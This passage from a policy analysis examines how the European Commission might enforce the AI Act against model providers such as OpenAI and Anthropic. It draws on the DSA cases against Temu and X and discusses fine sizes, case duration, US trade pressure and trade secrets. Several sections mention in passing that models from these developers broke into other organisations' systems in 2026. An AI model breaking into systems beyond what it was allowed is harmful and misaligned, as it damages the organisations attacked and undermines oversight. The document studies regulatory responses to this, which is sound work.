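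In a statement reprinted by Moedani, Temu called its fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first risk assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems. It still submitted a plan, which the Commission accepted in October, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu now has four months to produce a new assessment, covering the six months to 30 November 2026.

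### How far the comparison carries over

Temu's case is the closer parallel to a case against OpenAI or Anthropic, because Bloomberg's sources expect the Commission to accuse those companies of poor risk assessment too. The Commission criticised Temu for relying on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. It also hired an independent organisation to buy products from Temu, and many of the chargers and toys failed safety tests. An evaluation under Article 92 could similarly show that a model is more dangerous than its developer's assessment suggests.

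Much of the evidence against X was visible from outside the company. Fabbri (2026) explains in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that Commission staff tried the advertising archive and found that every report, even an empty one, took three minutes and 20 seconds to arrive. A missing training summary would be just as easy to prove, but a badly run internal test would be harder, and the Commission would have to investigate it without inspections or formal interviews.

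Two cases are too few to predict how long a case against a model provider would take, but they give a rough idea. If the Commission opens proceedings in December 2026 and takes 19 to 24 months, it will decide in the second half of 2028.

X's court challenge could also affect the rules on models. The Commission addressed its decision to X's European company, two parent companies and Musk personally. Fabbri shows that the Commission borrowed the "single economic unit" concept from competition law to treat all four as the provider of X. One of the parents, X.AI Holdings, argues that the DSA does not allow this, according to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026).

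If the court sides with the Commission, it will strengthen the argument for counting a whole group's turnover under Article 101, although the AI Act's definition of a provider would still weaken that argument. X.AI Holdings also complains that it did not get full access to the file. The procedural regulation for models restricts access in a similar way, so a ruling on that point could matter for model providers too.

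### Whether the fines are large enough

Fabbri calls the DSA fines so far "small-scale", and The Next Web describes Temu's as "a deliberate floor rather than a deterrent ceiling". Temu's fine was about 7% of the maximum. For OpenAI, 7% of the AI Act's maximum would be about $28 million based on its 2025 revenue, or about what it spent in seven hours that year. Even the maximum fine, 3% of revenue, would be less than 0.1% of the $500 billion at which investors valued the company in October 2025.

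EU officials reply that the legal limit is "a maximum, not a target", according to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*. The Commission fined X roughly 5% of the company's own revenue, which shows that it will sometimes go much closer to the limit, at least if that revenue is the right measure. The limit also rises quickly for companies that grow as fast as AI developers.

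Fabbri mainly argues that large companies probably worry more about having their internal workings exposed than about fines of this size. That seems right for AI developers, who need customers and governments to trust them. But exposure deters only if the findings become public. MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026) reports that the Commission published its decision on X in May 2026, months after a committee of the US House of Representatives had released it. The procedural regulation does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on models, which weakens what may be its best deterrent.

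### Slow cases and short-lived models

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight does not give regulators the tools to supervise AI agents and intervene when necessary. Temu's complaint about an outdated assessment suggests how this problem would look in practice. By late 2028, OpenAI and Anthropic will almost certainly have replaced the models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, and the companies will say their safeguards have changed too.

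The best reply is that a developer's methods last longer than its models. A finding that a company ignored warnings from its test environment would also be relevant to its next model. The Commission can also request changes under Article 93 before imposing a fine, and Temu's new assessment shows that an old infringement can lead to a remedy for current risks. This reply is weaker if a dangerous model causes harm within weeks of its release.

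Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that governments can pay for the necessary expertise. *The EU adopts an Action Plan on AI risks and cyber threats* (Cuomo, 2026) reports a 2027 target for the Commission's testing capacity. If the Commission meets that target, it could use the capacity in a case opened now, before deciding it.

### Pressure from the United States

Because the Commission also handles trade, the US government can use trade to put pressure on its enforcement of digital rules. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened restrictions on European companies, including the model developer Mistral AI, if the EU continued to enforce such rules against American firms. Later that month, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed the DSA, from entering the United States.

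On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X's challenge in the General Court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Commission spokesman Regnier replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens and that the Commission had a solid case.

EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, sees the fine on X as proof that the law can "bite" despite political pressure (EDRi's *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025)). The French Foreign Ministry's *European commission fine against X* (2025) also supported the decision and called compliance obligatory.

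These replies show that the Commission has not given in, but pressure may still have influenced the size or timing of a fine. According to press reports, the Commission delayed a competition fine on Google for several days in September 2025 because its trade commissioner feared it would endanger a deal on car tariffs. It then fined Google €2.95 billion. Nobody has shown that similar concerns reduced the fine on X, but an enforcer with no role in trade would not face that suspicion.

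A case about the break-ins might provoke less opposition in Washington than one about online speech. American officials would find it hard to argue that only Europeans object to how these companies handle dangerous models, given the Federal Trade Commission's reported demands for documents and the June order against Anthropic.

### The threat of losing the EU market

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies' tendency to follow EU rules to keep access to the EU market. On this view, the power to restrict or recall a model should deter providers more than any fine. If EU customers bring in a tenth of a developer's revenue, losing them for four months would cost it about 3.3% of its annual revenue, more than the maximum fine of 3%. The developer might also lose those customers to a rival permanently.

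Providers may not believe a threat to recall a widely used model, because they know how much disruption a recall would cause. A threat is much more believable if the model is new and has few customers, or if the restriction is limited, such as a pause on new sales.

### Whether cooperation shows an effect

Virkkunen said some providers received no request in August because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission, which suggests that she thinks early cooperation is working. ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 by September, but this does not clearly support her view, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both offered EU bodies access to models before the powers began, perhaps to win goodwill or European customers.

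The two companies' replies to the AI Office's formal questions will be better evidence. If the replies are more complete than the documents the companies volunteered about the break-ins, the threat of fines has probably made a difference.

### Trade secrets and delayed launches

The industry groups BSA and CCIA Europe think the danger is overreach, because deep access to models could expose trade secrets. Confidential documents do get out, as when the House committee released the X decision, which the Commission had marked "SENSITIVE". X also had a copy, so the leak may not have come from the Commission. The Future of Life Institute replies that tests with shallower access would be unreliable, and testing on the provider's own servers would meet most of both sides' concerns.

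BusinessEurope warned in 2022 that broad rules would make Europe lose access to AI systems. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones in 2024, citing the DMA, and released them there the following spring, about five months after their American launch. The AI Office's powers over models should cause fewer such delays, because a provider does not need the Office's approval before a release. A developer might still wait because it is unsure what the Office will accept as an adequate risk assessment. That would harm European customers, and the Commission could reduce the harm by publishing clearer guidelines and its reasons for closing or pursuing each case.
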